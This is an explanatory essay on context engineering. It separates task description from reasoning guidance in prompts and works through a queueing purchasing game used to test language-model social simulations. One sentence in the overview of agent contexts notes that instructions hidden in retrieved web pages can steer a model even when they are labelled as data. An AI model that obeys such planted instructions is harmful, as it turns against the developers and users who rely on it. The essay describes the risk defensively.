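# Context engineering for language models: describing the task versus guiding the reasoning

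## What goes into a prompt, and what context engineering means

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, which is called the prompt. Context engineering is the practice of deciding what goes into the prompt, especially in software that assembles prompts automatically. A prompt can describe a task or advise the model on how to think about it, and people often write prompts that do both.

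*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a board deciding whether to approve a fixed three-year, 5-million-dollar plan to expand a software business. One director might paste the plan into a chatbot and ask only whether to approve it. Another might add that the company has eleven months of cash left, that the board cannot change the budget after the vote, and that the two largest customers renew in March. A third might leave those facts out and tell the model to list the plan's assumptions and make the best case against approval before giving a recommendation.

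The facts about cash and customers are task description, which covers the situation, rules, information and goal. The instruction to argue against approval first is reasoning guidance, which covers how to think about the task, such as which steps to take or what to weigh. Each can partly substitute for the other. A model told to list its assumptions may well raise the question of cash without a reminder. Giving the model the cash figure may also lead it to dwell on the risk without being told to. But the model can't work out the figure of eleven months through careful reasoning if nobody supplied it.

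Role prompts are hard to classify as either task description or reasoning guidance. Loweimi and colleagues contrast a bare "Act as an expert CFO" with a version that lists a chief financial officer's responsibilities, including cash discipline, downside risk and measurable return. The longer version is mostly reasoning guidance, since it lists what to weigh. The bare title may have very little effect. They cite a study of 162 personas, four model families and 2,410 factual questions in which adding a persona did not improve accuracy.

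### What the model conditions on

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one and appends it. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write this standard picture as

$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

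Here $C$ is the context, $Y$ is the output, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the context and the tokens before it.

After training, $\theta$ is fixed, so a user can change the answer only through $C$ and through settings such as how randomly the software picks tokens. Each new token also depends on $y_{<t}$, the text the model has already written, so reasoning that comes before an answer can change the answer. Reasoning guidance presumably works at least partly in this way, by changing the steps the model writes before its conclusion.

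The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, list windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. They estimate that *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long. Researchers define "context" differently. Belcak and colleagues count the model's output, including any written-out thinking, as an "output context". Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, use the word only for the input, which they describe as the usual sense among people who build agents.

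An agent is an application that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. Tirmazi and colleagues describe how the context fills up in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Every call begins with a system prompt, a fixed block of instructions about the model's role and operating rules. In Codex, this runs to several hundred lines and includes details such as which search command to prefer. Next come definitions of the available tools, then the user's message, or user prompt. If the model requests a tool, the agent runs it, appends the result (such as a file's contents or an error message) and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

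Developers often add worked examples of the task (few-shot prompting) and documents fetched by a search step (retrieval-augmented generation). The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. Bousetouane (2026) points out in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that the model handles trusted and untrusted tokens by the same mechanism, so an instruction hidden in a retrieved web page can influence the model's behaviour even if the developer has labelled the page as data.

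### What prompting leaves alone

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Its effect lasts as long as the text stays in the context, and the next conversation starts from the same model. In *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish training, which builds general capabilities into the weights, from prompt and context engineering, which adapt those capabilities to a task when the model is used.

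Research on prompts often uses three training terms. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example inputs paired with the responses its developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces those judgements with automated checks, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

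A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought even when the prompt contains no reasoning guidance. Feng and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with showing that large-scale training on outcomes alone can produce this behavior. Laboratories have changed their prompting advice as these models have spread.

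### Where the term came from

Developers took up the phrase "context engineering" in June 2025, but accounts of its origin conflict. Manning's *Context Engineering*, a book in progress, credits Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, with coining it in a post on 19 June. A social media thread from 15 June, *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025), already credits Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, so Lütke cannot have been first. Cognition, quoted in *Context Engineering* (2025), a blog post on agent design, explains that prompt engineering meant the effort of writing a task in the ideal format for a chatbot, and that context engineering means doing this automatically in a dynamic system.

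Within days, Harrison Chase, who runs the agent-software company LangChain, offered a fuller definition. In *The rise of "context engineering"*, Chase (2025) describes it as building dynamic systems that give a model the right information and tools in the right format, so that it can plausibly do the task. Chase also suggests diagnosing failures by checking whether the model lacked something it needed or had everything and still got it wrong, because the two problems need different fixes. Later that month, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known definition, "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step".

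In a talk that July, *Why “Context Engineering” Matters* (2025), the writer Drew Breunig recalled people dismissing the term as "another marketing term". He answered that within a month it had reached over a quarter of the search volume of "prompt engineering", though search volume can show only that people adopted the name. Chase conceded that agent builders had already been doing the work for a year or two. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, trace it much further back, to the context-aware computing of the 1990s, when designers tried to make devices respond to a user's location and surroundings. They define context as any information that characterises the people, programs and places relevant to an interaction. This is useful as history, but the definition is broad enough to cover most of interface design.

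### Two definitions

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. It defines prompt engineering as methods for writing and organising instructions, and context engineering as "strategies for curating and maintaining the optimal set of tokens" while a model runs. Anthropic argues that curation matters because a model's attention is limited. Every token can attend to every other, so $n$ tokens create $n^2$ pairwise relationships, and a model's recall of what is in its context gets worse as the context grows, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic therefore advises finding the smallest set of informative tokens that makes the desired outcome likely. For system prompts, it recommends "strong heuristics to guide behavior" as a middle course between brittle if-then rules and vague generalities. Some of those heuristics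 would guide reasoning, but Anthropic does not treat reasoning guidance as a separate component.

Mei and colleagues, who surveyed more than 1,400 papers, put the idea into symbols. In prompt engineering, they write, the context was one fixed string: $C = \text{prompt}$. Context engineering replaces it with an assembly,

$$C = \mathcal{A}(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a function that formats the components and joins them together. The survey names six of these, and the board's decision could fill them like this:

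| Component | What it holds | In the board's case |
|---|---|---|
| $c_{\text{instr}}$ | System instructions and rules | "Advise the board in one page" |
| $c_{\text{know}}$ | External knowledge, such as retrieved documents | The plan and last year's accounts |
| $c_{\text{tools}}$ | Definitions of available tools | A spreadsheet calculator |
| $c_{\text{mem}}$ | Information from earlier interactions | Notes from the board's last session |
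| $c_{\text{state}}$ | The current state of the user, the world or other agents | Today's cash balance |
| $c_{\text{query}}$ | The user's immediate request | "Should we approve this?" |

The aim is then to choose the whole set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that retrieve, select and assemble these pieces:

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\text{Reward}\left(P_\theta(Y \mid C_{\mathcal{F}}(\tau)),\, Y^*_\tau\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to } |C| \le L_{\max}$$

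The objective is an average over many tasks $\tau$ drawn from the kind of work the system will face. For each task, the functions build a context, the model answers, and the answer is scored against an ideal one, $Y^*_\tau$. The best functions are those with the highest average score, provided that no context exceeds the length limit $L_{\max}$. The goal is a procedure that builds a good context for every task, whereas the goal of prompt engineering is one good string. The survey defines the best documents to retrieve in a similar way, as those with the most mutual information with the ideal answer given the query, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about the answer once the question is known.

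This objective defines a goal but not a method for reaching it. It also requires a score, which is easy to obtain for arithmetic but much harder for the board example, where nobody has an ideal recommendation to compare against. Nor does the objective distinguish between the reasons a piece of text helps. The cash balance goes into $c_{\text{state}}$, but the instruction to argue against approval first can only go into $c_{\text{instr}}$, along with the page limit. The mathematics would allow a researcher to split $c_{\text{instr}}$ in two and vary each part separately, but the survey does not do so. It covers task instructions, input data and chain-of-thought prompts under the single heading of prompt engineering and context generation.

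### How people use the term in late 2026

Recent definitions of context engineering mostly concern supplying information to the model. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as deciding what information reaches a model, in what form, and when. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) says that context engineering "curates what the model reads", and the paper sorts inputs by how long they should stay: permanently, until the next decision, or as part of a growing record. *WTF is context engineering?* (October 2026), an explainer from the software company PostHog, gives the example of the company's installation agent, which draws on current documentation, more than 40 example applications and hand-written instructions. Those instructions mix known pitfalls, which are facts about the task, with step-by-step guides, which are closer to advice on how to proceed.

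Much of the research is about what an agent can safely discard. Compaction means replacing a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Belcak and colleagues found that models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks when they compacted often. They also found that, for three open models, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much at a window size of 256,000 tokens as at 16,000. Tirmazi and colleagues set a harder test. They had Anthropic's compaction service compress a list of 15,000 items, after telling it that they would only ask which items were on the list, and the answers were close to random guessing. The results probably differ because Belcak's agents could go back to their files, while answers in the list test had to come from the compressed text alone.

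Too much context, or incorrect context, also causes problems. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) lists four ways long contexts fail: a mistake enters the context and keeps recurring, the context's length crowds out what the model learned in training, irrelevant material influences the answer, or parts of the context contradict each other. His favourite example of the first is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon*. It spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard, although the guard wants lemonade in the original game and tea in the 2004 remake.

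Bousetouane, who works at a start-up that evaluates agents, graded contexts on seven criteria, including role clarity, grounding and tool descriptions. None of the criteria concerns advice on how to reason, and he classes chain-of-thought prompting as "instruction scaffolding", together with the agent's role and scope. He gave the same model poor, structured and hardened contexts and found that the grades predicted its behaviour. Better-grounded contexts, for example, were associated with fewer hallucinations. But each step from poor to hardened changes several things at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one kind of text.

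A newer term, "harness engineering", means work on the software around the model. Chase told VentureBeat that it extends context engineering, but Feng and colleagues separate the two. In their account, context engineering determines what information a single model call receives, while the harness maintains the tools, memory and other resources that persist between calls.

A few accounts do set reasoning apart, but they draw the boundary in different places. *Context Engineering Is the New Prompt Engineering* (2026), a trade article, assigns reasoning to the prompt and subject matter to the context, which leaves it unclear where the statement of the task belongs. Feng and colleagues treat task specification and the organisation of reasoning as separate branches of prompt engineering, and limit context engineering to the supply of information. Loweimi and colleagues make building the context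 and guiding the reasoning separate steps in writing a prompt, but their paper is a tutorial and measures neither. Kong, Jin and Zhang used the split in experiments, in a January 2026 paper on simulating human subjects with language models, and called the two parts context formation and context navigation.

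## Separating the task representation from the reasoning strategy

The split between representing a task and reasoning about it goes back to Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving* (1971), which summarises some fifteen years of research in which they and their colleagues watched people solve puzzles and wrote programs to imitate them. They distinguish the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is how a particular person represents the problem to work on it. A problem space contains the states of knowledge a person could reach and the operations that lead between them. People solve the problem by searching this space. Because they can visit only about ten states a minute, they use rules of thumb to decide where to look.

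One of their puzzles replaces the digits in a sum with letters: DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters, and someone who tried five a minute would need about a month. Many people finish within ten minutes, because they start with the columns they know most about. D + D is 10, so T must be 0, with 1 to carry. The rule of starting with the best-known columns is part of the reasoning strategy, while the representation is the puzzle seen as a set of possible assignments.

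Sometimes a better representation removes the search altogether. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament and the organisers want to hold as few matches as possible. Comparing all the possible draws would take impossibly long, but someone who notices that each match eliminates exactly one player can see that every draw takes 108 matches.

Some critics concluded from cases like this that the hard part is over once a person has chosen a problem space. Simon and Newell reply that people who have solved one letter puzzle already have the right space for the next, yet still find it hard. Search is therefore a separate part of the work, though it depends on the representation, because the structure of a problem space determines which search methods a person can use. The theory is much weaker on where problem spaces come from, the question that matters most to anyone trying to improve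 a task description. Simon and Newell admit that they have only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" to it.

*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) gives an example of two people who represented the same puzzle differently. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A nine-year-old girl imagined the crossings one by one and found a solution that took five. A 60-year-old man treated the puzzle as arithmetic and answered that 400 pounds of men would take two trips. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he supposed there must be a system of ropes. The experimenter then told him to assume someone had to row it back, and he switched to a representation much like the girl's. This addition was pure task description, because it gave him a fact about the boat and no advice on how to think.

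### Problems with the same structure and different descriptions

Two problems are isomorphs if every state and every move in one has a counterpart in the other. Isomorphs let researchers change a problem's description while keeping its structure the same. The usual starting point is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. John Hayes and Simon disguised this puzzle as a tea ceremony. A host starts out performing five tasks of differing nobility for two guests, and the senior guest must end up with all five. The people correspond to pegs, the tasks to disks, and the rules about who may take over which task to the rules about disk size.

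Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988) cite Simon and Hayes's 1976 finding that students who had learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi did not realise on their own that the tea ceremony problem has the same structure. Hayes and Simon also recorded one man thinking aloud as he worked through the instructions. He took the ritual question "may I perform this onerous task for you?" as an offer of help that left the task with its original owner. He reread the sentence only after he saw that the goal required tasks to pass from one person to another and that he had no move that would do this. VanLehn concludes more generally that understanding and search often alternate or blend together.

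Other isomorphs let researchers measure the effect on difficulty. In one pair, monsters hold globes of different sizes, and they pass the globes to each other in one version and change the globes' sizes in the other. People took about twice as long, on average, when the monsters changed the sizes. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) then compared a wider range of isomorphs. People needed an average of 29.39 minutes for the hardest and 1.83 minutes for the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs. To explain the 16-fold difference, Kotovsky and colleagues proposed that people search a finer-grained space than the one the puzzle's designers had in mind, so that a single official move takes several mental steps.

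Not every change of description matters. VanLehn reports that replacing the missionaries and cannibals of a river-crossing puzzle with elves and men had no measurable effect on solution times or moves, and concedes that nobody could yet say how harmless changes differ from harmful ones. Solution times also depend on how people work on a puzzle. According to *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move the pieces on a screen solved the size-changing monster problem in half the time that others needed with paper and pencil. A new description may therefore change how people understand a problem, make each step of the search harder, or both, and solution times cannot separate these effects.

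### The formal model

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, apply this theory to simulated subjects, which are language models that researchers ask to respond as participants in a human experiment would. They describe a human response with three inputs. The query $Q$ is the text that participants see, the context $C_H$ is the way participants represent the task, and the navigation strategy $N_H$ is the way they reason within that representation. The response is then

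$$Y_H \sim f_H(Q, C_H, N_H)$$

where $\sim$ means "is a random draw from", since people don't all answer alike. $C$ is narrower here than in the formulas for context engineering, where it stands for everything in the prompt.

In the main example, people decide in turn whether to order a product of unknown quality after seeing how long they would have to wait. Some buyers know the quality in one condition, which makes a long queue a good sign, but nobody knows it in the other. $Q$ includes the payoffs and the current waiting time. $C$ covers whether a participant sees the wait as a possible sign of quality or only as a drawback. $N$ covers whether the participant revises a belief about quality based on earlier purchases or just compares expected payoffs.

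For a language model the response is $Y \sim f_{\text{LLM}}(Q, C, N)$, and the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. Kong and colleagues define three cases:

| The prompt supplies | The model infers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ (baseline) | $C_{\text{Base}} \sim P_{\text{LLM}}(C \mid Q)$, then $N_{\text{Base}} \sim P_{\text{LLM}}(N \mid Q, C_{\text{Base}})$ | $f_{\text{LLM}}(Q, C_{\text{Base}}, N_{\text{Base}})$ |
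| $Q$ and $C_H$ (context formation) | $N_{\text{CF}} \sim P_{\text{LLM}}(N \mid Q, C_H)$ | $f_{\text{LLM}}(Q, C_H, N_{\text{CF}})$ |
| $Q$, $C_H$ and $N_H$ (context formation and navigation) | Nothing further | $f_{\text{LLM}}(Q, C_H, N_H)$ |

The baseline response is therefore an average over everything the model might take the task to be and every way it might then reason:

$$P(Y \mid Q) = \sum_C \sum_N P_{\text{LLM}}(C \mid Q)\, P_{\text{LLM}}(N \mid Q, C)\, f_{\text{LLM}}(Y \mid Q, C, N)$$

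The gaps multiply, as a example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the model sees the queue as a possible sign of quality in 20 of 100 baseline runs, and revises its beliefs in half of those. Only 10 runs then follow the route people take. Supplying the context raises this to 50, and supplying the strategy as well raises it to 100.

The equations are a way of organising the possible errors, not evidence that a model settles on a representation before it picks a strategy. Researchers can only guess at $C_{\text{Base}}$ from the reasoning the model writes out.

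Kong and colleagues argue that navigation helps only when the model already has an accurate context. Testing that claim would require a prompt that supplies $Q$ and specific reasoning advice as $N_H$ but leaves the model to infer $C$. None of their designs includes such a prompt. The closest is the baseline prompt, which adds a generic request to reason step by step. Specific advice might have a larger effect, since it can give the model clues about what kind of task it faces.

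### Whether models and people respond alike

The argument assumes that $f_{\text{LLM}}$ is close to $f_H$ when $Q$, $C$ and $N$ are the same. If so, any mismatch between simulated and human subjects must come from the context or the strategy, and a good enough prompt can remove it. Otherwise, a model could represent a task as people do, follow the same advice and still answer differently.

Kong and colleagues support the assumption by citing leading models' performance in mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. But most such tasks have right answers, so a model and a person who both answer correctly will agree even if they reasoned differently. Behavioural experiments are often interesting because people depart from the calculated optimum, and in those cases a model's skill at calculation can make it less like a person. Kong and colleagues themselves cite studies in which models behaved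 more rationally than human subjects.

Simon and Newell faced the same problem when they assessed the Logic Theorist, their early program for proving theorems. It found proofs, but they held that it could explain human thinking only to the extent that it used the same processes as people. They used chess as an example of how the processes can differ. Human players follow one line of moves, return to the starting position and try another. A program that keeps a list of promising positions and switches between them searches more efficiently, but people can't work that way because their short-term memory holds only about seven symbols. Language models have different limits from people, so advice such as "weigh the alternatives" may lead to quite different reasoning in a person and in a model.

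The paper also cites more relevant evidence from simulations that reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments in psychology and management, and eight of nine classic experiments on operations decisions. But these counts measure whether an effect reappeared, while the assumption is about the whole distribution of responses. Kong and colleagues also describe the prompts in the operations study as typical of the baseline approach, which leaves the model to infer both $C$ and $N$. Success with such a prompt suggests that the whole chain worked well enough on those tasks, but it can't show that $f_{\text{LLM}}$ in particular resembles $f_H$.

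It is also unclear what "the same input" would be. $C_H$ is a state of mind, while the model gets a paragraph that researchers wrote and has to interpret it. The paragraph may include facts that the human participants never saw, such as the existence of a second experimental condition. People also don't all share one representation. Kong and colleagues reply that pilot studies and manipulation checks keep interpretations similar in controlled experiments. This is plausible for a well-run study, but the two people with the boat puzzle show how much interpretations can differ at first.

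A direct test would give human participants the full prompt, including the reasoning advice, and compare the spread of their answers with the model's. Kong and colleagues instead compare their simulations with published results from people who saw the original instructions. A match is only weak evidence for the assumption, because for published experiments they derive the reasoning advice from the original researchers' explanation of the result. A mismatch would not refute it, since they could blame the wording of $C$ or $N$. The split is useful even if the assumption is false, because researchers can still add one kind of text at a time and measure what changes.

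### A test for borderline cases

An experiment of that kind needs a rule for sorting sentences, and a workable one is to ask whether a sentence makes a claim about the situation or prescribes a mental step. "Some buyers know what the product is worth" could be false, so it is task description. "Compare the expected payoffs before you decide" can't be true or false, so it is reasoning guidance. Most of what Kong and colleagues wrote for the purchasing game is easy to sort this way. In their context text, they explain the two conditions and state which one the subject is in. In their navigation text, they advise the model to start from a belief about what it can't observe, update that belief "with a mix of reasoning and intuition", and decide accordingly.

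Worked examples are harder to classify. A past question with its answer shows what counts as a correct answer, which is part of the task. If the example also includes the intermediate steps, it demonstrates a way of reasoning that the model may copy even without an instruction. An experimenter can separate the two by deleting the steps and keeping the answers.

Whether a persona describes the task or guides the reasoning depends on what it changes. "You are a buyer with $4 who does not know the product's quality" describes the task, because it states what the buyer has and knows. "You are a cautious buyer" is closer to guidance, because it changes how heavily the model weighs a loss, even though it is phrased as a description. In a simulation it could be both, because caution may be a measured trait of the participant the model is simulating.

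A list of subgoals is usually guidance. In the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, "first move the two smaller disks to the middle peg" is advice on how to search, and VanLehn counts forming subgoals among the general search strategies that novices use. The list becomes part of the task if skipping a subgoal would make the answer wrong, as when a client asks for a budget followed by a timetable. Research on restated problems can obscure this distinction by treating decomposition as a kind of rewrite.

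"Consider what the queue tells you" prescribes a mental step, but it also assumes that the queue carries information about quality. That is true when some buyers know the quality, because they lengthen the queue by ordering good products, but false when nobody knows. The navigation text has a milder version of this problem because it includes an instruction to consider what "the observable cue" suggests. A cleaner experiment would move the claim into the task description ("informed buyers order only good products") and keep the advice general ("consider what each piece of information implies").

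Even a plain statement of fact can contain reasoning. VanLehn discusses a puzzle in which Al is bigger than Carl, Bob is smaller than Carl, and the solver must say who is smallest. Someone who remarks that it can't be Carl, because Bob is smaller, has stated a fact about the situation and taken a step towards the answer. VanLehn calls such additions elaborations, and finds that they could count equally well as understanding or as search. In the tennis tournament problem, the elaboration "each match eliminates exactly one player" is a fact about the tournament that nearly gives the solution.

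The test must therefore also check whether the sentence adds information or follows from what is already in the prompt. If it follows, the prompt writer has done some of the reasoning for the model, so better answers would not show that the model had been missing facts.

### A three-way alternative

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, sort prompts differently, using three ideas from linguistics. A frame sets the criteria for a judgement, salience is which information the prompt emphasizes, and construal is what kind of problem the prompt presents the task as. They tested each idea on a different benchmark with three small open models, changing only the instruction and keeping the examples fixed.

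For frames, the models read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The instruction was either neutral or told the model to focus on one of those relations. For salience, the models judged claims against a set of candidate sentences and listed the ones they relied on. One instruction told them to identify the relevant evidence before judging, and others told them to focus on evidence for the claim or on evidence against it. For construal, the models answered questions that require several facts. Some were bridge questions, where one fact leads to another, and the rest were comparison questions. Some instructions presented every question as a bridge question or every question as a comparison question, and others asked for a direct answer or for supporting facts first.

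| Measure | SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames: examples whose label changed between instructions | 57% | 24% | 35% |
| Frames: average gain in recall for the label in focus | 18 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| Salience: change in evidence score when told to find evidence first | +0.026 | −0.024 | +0.020 |
| Construal: change in joint score when the instruction matched the question type | −0.003 | −0.014 | −0.002 |

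Recall for a label is the share of examples with that correct label that the model labels correctly. The evidence score measures, from 0 to 1, how much the sentences the model chose overlap with the correct ones. The joint score multiplies a similar measure for supporting facts by one for the answer.

Frames had the clearest effects, but they often improved some results while worsening others. With a frame that focused on whether the premise left the question open, Qwen3-4B's recall for such cases rose from 89% to 97%, but its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 75%. Some salience instructions also changed judgements substantially. Telling Mistral-7B to look for evidence against a claim raised its recall for refuted claims from 11% to 30% and cut its recall for supported claims from 71% to 38%. Presenting a question as the right type made almost no difference.

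Kim and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, in which frames are the most direct form of control and construal is the deepest and least stable. The experiment can't establish that, because each category had its own benchmark and each condition had a single wording. The models were also told not to explain their reasoning, and the output format put the verdict before the evidence and the answer before its supporting facts. Even a model told to find the evidence first had to write its verdict first. If reasoning guidance works partly through the steps a model writes before its answer, this setup gave it little chance to work.

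All three categories mix description with guidance. The neutral frame only states the task, while "Focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false" is guidance because it prescribes what to attend to. A small model might still interpret it as a new question, whether there is a contradiction, and the shift in labels fits either interpretation. Among the salience instructions, the one to find evidence first sets the order of steps, while the one to focus on supporting evidence also includes a rule for choosing the label, which is part of the task. The construal instruction "Interpret the question as requiring a bridge between multiple facts" resembles the sentence about the queue. It prescribes a way of reading and also implies a claim about the question. That claim is true for the bridge questions but false for the comparisons, which made up half the sample.

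The two-part scheme is also ambiguous about salience. Kong and colleagues, following Simon and Newell, treat working out which information is relevant as part of forming the representation. But a prompt can influence this step with either a fact ("informed buyers order only good products") or an instruction ("pay attention to the queue"). The true-or-prescribed test classifies the text of a prompt, so it counts the instruction as guidance even though the instruction may change how the model represents the task.

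## A purchasing game that adds the two parts in turn

The queueing game that Kong and colleagues simulate began as an experiment with people. In *Inferring Quality from Wait Time*, Kremer and Debo (2016) asked how shoppers decide about a product of unknown quality when some other shoppers know how good it is. Informed shoppers buy only good products, so good products tend to have longer waits. An uninformed shopper might therefore put up with a long wait and walk away from a short one, a reaction known as "empty restaurant syndrome". Chicago Booth's *Why Long Lines Can be Good for Shoppers, and Business* gives the example of tourists who avoid empty restaurants in an unfamiliar city. Kremer and Debo explain that the tourists assume some of the people queueing elsewhere are locals who know where the food is good.

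### The rules and the two hypotheses

Four participants form a market, and in each round a firm offers them a new product that is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal chance. Each participant starts the round with $4 and decides whether to order. The computer puts the four in a random order but doesn't tell them their places. The firm makes one unit a week, so a buyer waits one week plus another week for every earlier order, at a cost of $1 a week. A buyer ends the round with $4 minus the cost of the wait plus the product's value, while anyone who declines keeps the $4.

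Kong and colleagues use two conditions from the experiment. In Q00, nobody learns the product's value before deciding. In Q50, each participant has a 50% chance of learning it. The instructions state this chance, so an uninformed participant in Q50 knows that others may be informed.

The first hypothesis is that uninformed participants buy less often at the shortest wait in Q50 than in Q00, because an empty queue may mean that informed people have already declined. The second is that longer waits deter uninformed participants less in Q50 than in Q00, because a long wait in Q50 is also evidence of quality.

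### What a purchase reveals

A buyer who ignores the queue values the product at 1.75, half of 3.50. Compared with declining, ordering gains 0.75 at a wait of 1 (1.75 − 1) and loses 0.25 at a wait of 2 (1.75 − 2). This is the right calculation in Q00, because nobody who ordered earlier had any information.

Now take an uninformed second buyer in Q50 who knows that exactly one person has already decided. Suppose that uninformed first buyers always order. Informed first buyers order only if the product is good. A good product therefore always gets an order from the first buyer, and a bad one gets an order half the time. If the first buyer ordered, the chance that the product is good rises from 1/2 to

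$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{order}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The product is now worth 2.33 on average, so ordering at a wait of 2 gains 0.33 on average. If the first buyer declined, they must have been informed and the product must be worthless, so ordering at a wait of 1 would lose 1.00. The second buyer should therefore order when the wait is 2 and decline when it is 1.

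The example makes two simplifying assumptions. Real uninformed buyers don't always order, and participants in the experiment didn't know their position. The second of these matters a great deal. A participant who sees a wait of 1 may be first in line, which says nothing about quality, or may come after informed people who declined. Suppose that uninformed buyers all order at a wait of 1 and decline at a wait of 2. With a good product, only the first in line ever sees a wait of 1. With a bad one, the second, third and fourth buyers see it with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A wait of 1 therefore lowers the chance of a good product to 1/(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or 35%. The same method gives the average gain from ordering at every wait:

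| Wait | Q00 | Q50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +0.75 | +0.22 |
| 2 weeks | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| 3 weeks | −1.25 | +0.50 |
| 4 weeks | −2.25 | −0.50 |

For a buyer who doesn't know their position, a wait of 2 is weak evidence that the product is bad, because informed buyers usually push the queue past 2 if the product is good, while the queue stops there if it is bad. A wait of 3 means an informed buyer has ordered, so the product must be good. Both hypotheses fit these numbers, because an empty queue is less attractive in Q50 and the gain falls much less as the wait grows. But the table assumes that everyone in the market reasons exactly, and real participants are much noisier.

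### How people played

Kremer and Debo's participants were 100 people from a subject pool at Pennsylvania State University, and each group of four considered 26 products. Two teams later repeated the experiment, one with 100 students at the University of South Carolina and the other with 104 at the University of Michigan (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, *Replication Report for "Inferring Quality from Wait Time"*, 2023). Both used the original instructions and software. They were part of a project that *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023) describes as the first large-scale replication study in operations management.

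The original participants bought at the shortest wait about 95% of the time in Q00 and 68% in Q50. In the replication, the rates were 95% and 80% in South Carolina, and 94% and 68% in Michigan. The second hypothesis also held at both sites, and the project's page for the experiment, UT Dallas' *Inferring Quality from Wait Time*, lists it as a full replication.

The tests use probit regression, which adds up a score from the circumstances of each decision and converts the score to a probability with $\Phi$, the cumulative normal curve. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of buying, 0.47 means 68% and 1.64 means 95%. For the first hypothesis, the model has a separate term for each wait in each condition:

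$$P(\text{buy}) = \Phi\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{w=2}^{4} \beta_w D_w + \sum_{w=1}^{4} \gamma_w D_w D_{Q50}\Big)$$

$D_w$ is 1 if the wait is $w$ and 0 otherwise, and $D_{Q50}$ is 1 in the Q50 condition. The coefficient $\gamma_1$ is the change in score at the shortest wait when some buyers may be informed, so it should be negative under the first hypothesis. Going from 95% to 68% lowers the score by about 1.2, close to the original estimate of −1.14.

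The second hypothesis uses a simpler model in which the score changes steadily with the wait:

$$P(\text{buy}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_1 w + \beta_2 D_{Q50} + \beta_3\, w\, D_{Q50})$$

Here $\beta_1$ is usually negative, because people dislike waiting. A positive $\beta_3$ means that each extra week discourages them less in Q50.

Davis and colleagues chose this second test in consultation with Kremer and Debo. The original test was only whether the purchase pattern differed between conditions, so a difference in any direction would have passed. The new test is stricter but still fairly loose. If people in Q50 bought less at a wait of 1 and behaved exactly as in Q00 at every longer wait, the slope would still be flatter and $\beta_3$ positive.

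People's inferences were also inaccurate. In another of Kremer and Debo's conditions, only 5% of buyers were informed, but according to Chicago Booth, the others acted as though 35% were.

### Three prompts for one model

Kong and colleagues ran the game with an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their baseline prompt contains instructions adapted from those for human subjects and a brief message to confirm that the model will comply. It then gives the current wait, along with the product's value if the subject is informed, and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a decision.

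For context formation, a description of the two conditions comes before all of this. It labels them Q00 and Q50 and specifies that each participant takes part in only one.

The third prompt keeps that description and adds the navigation text to the decision instructions. The navigation text contains advice about beliefs and "the observable cue". It doesn't mention queues, products or quality, and it is the same in both conditions.

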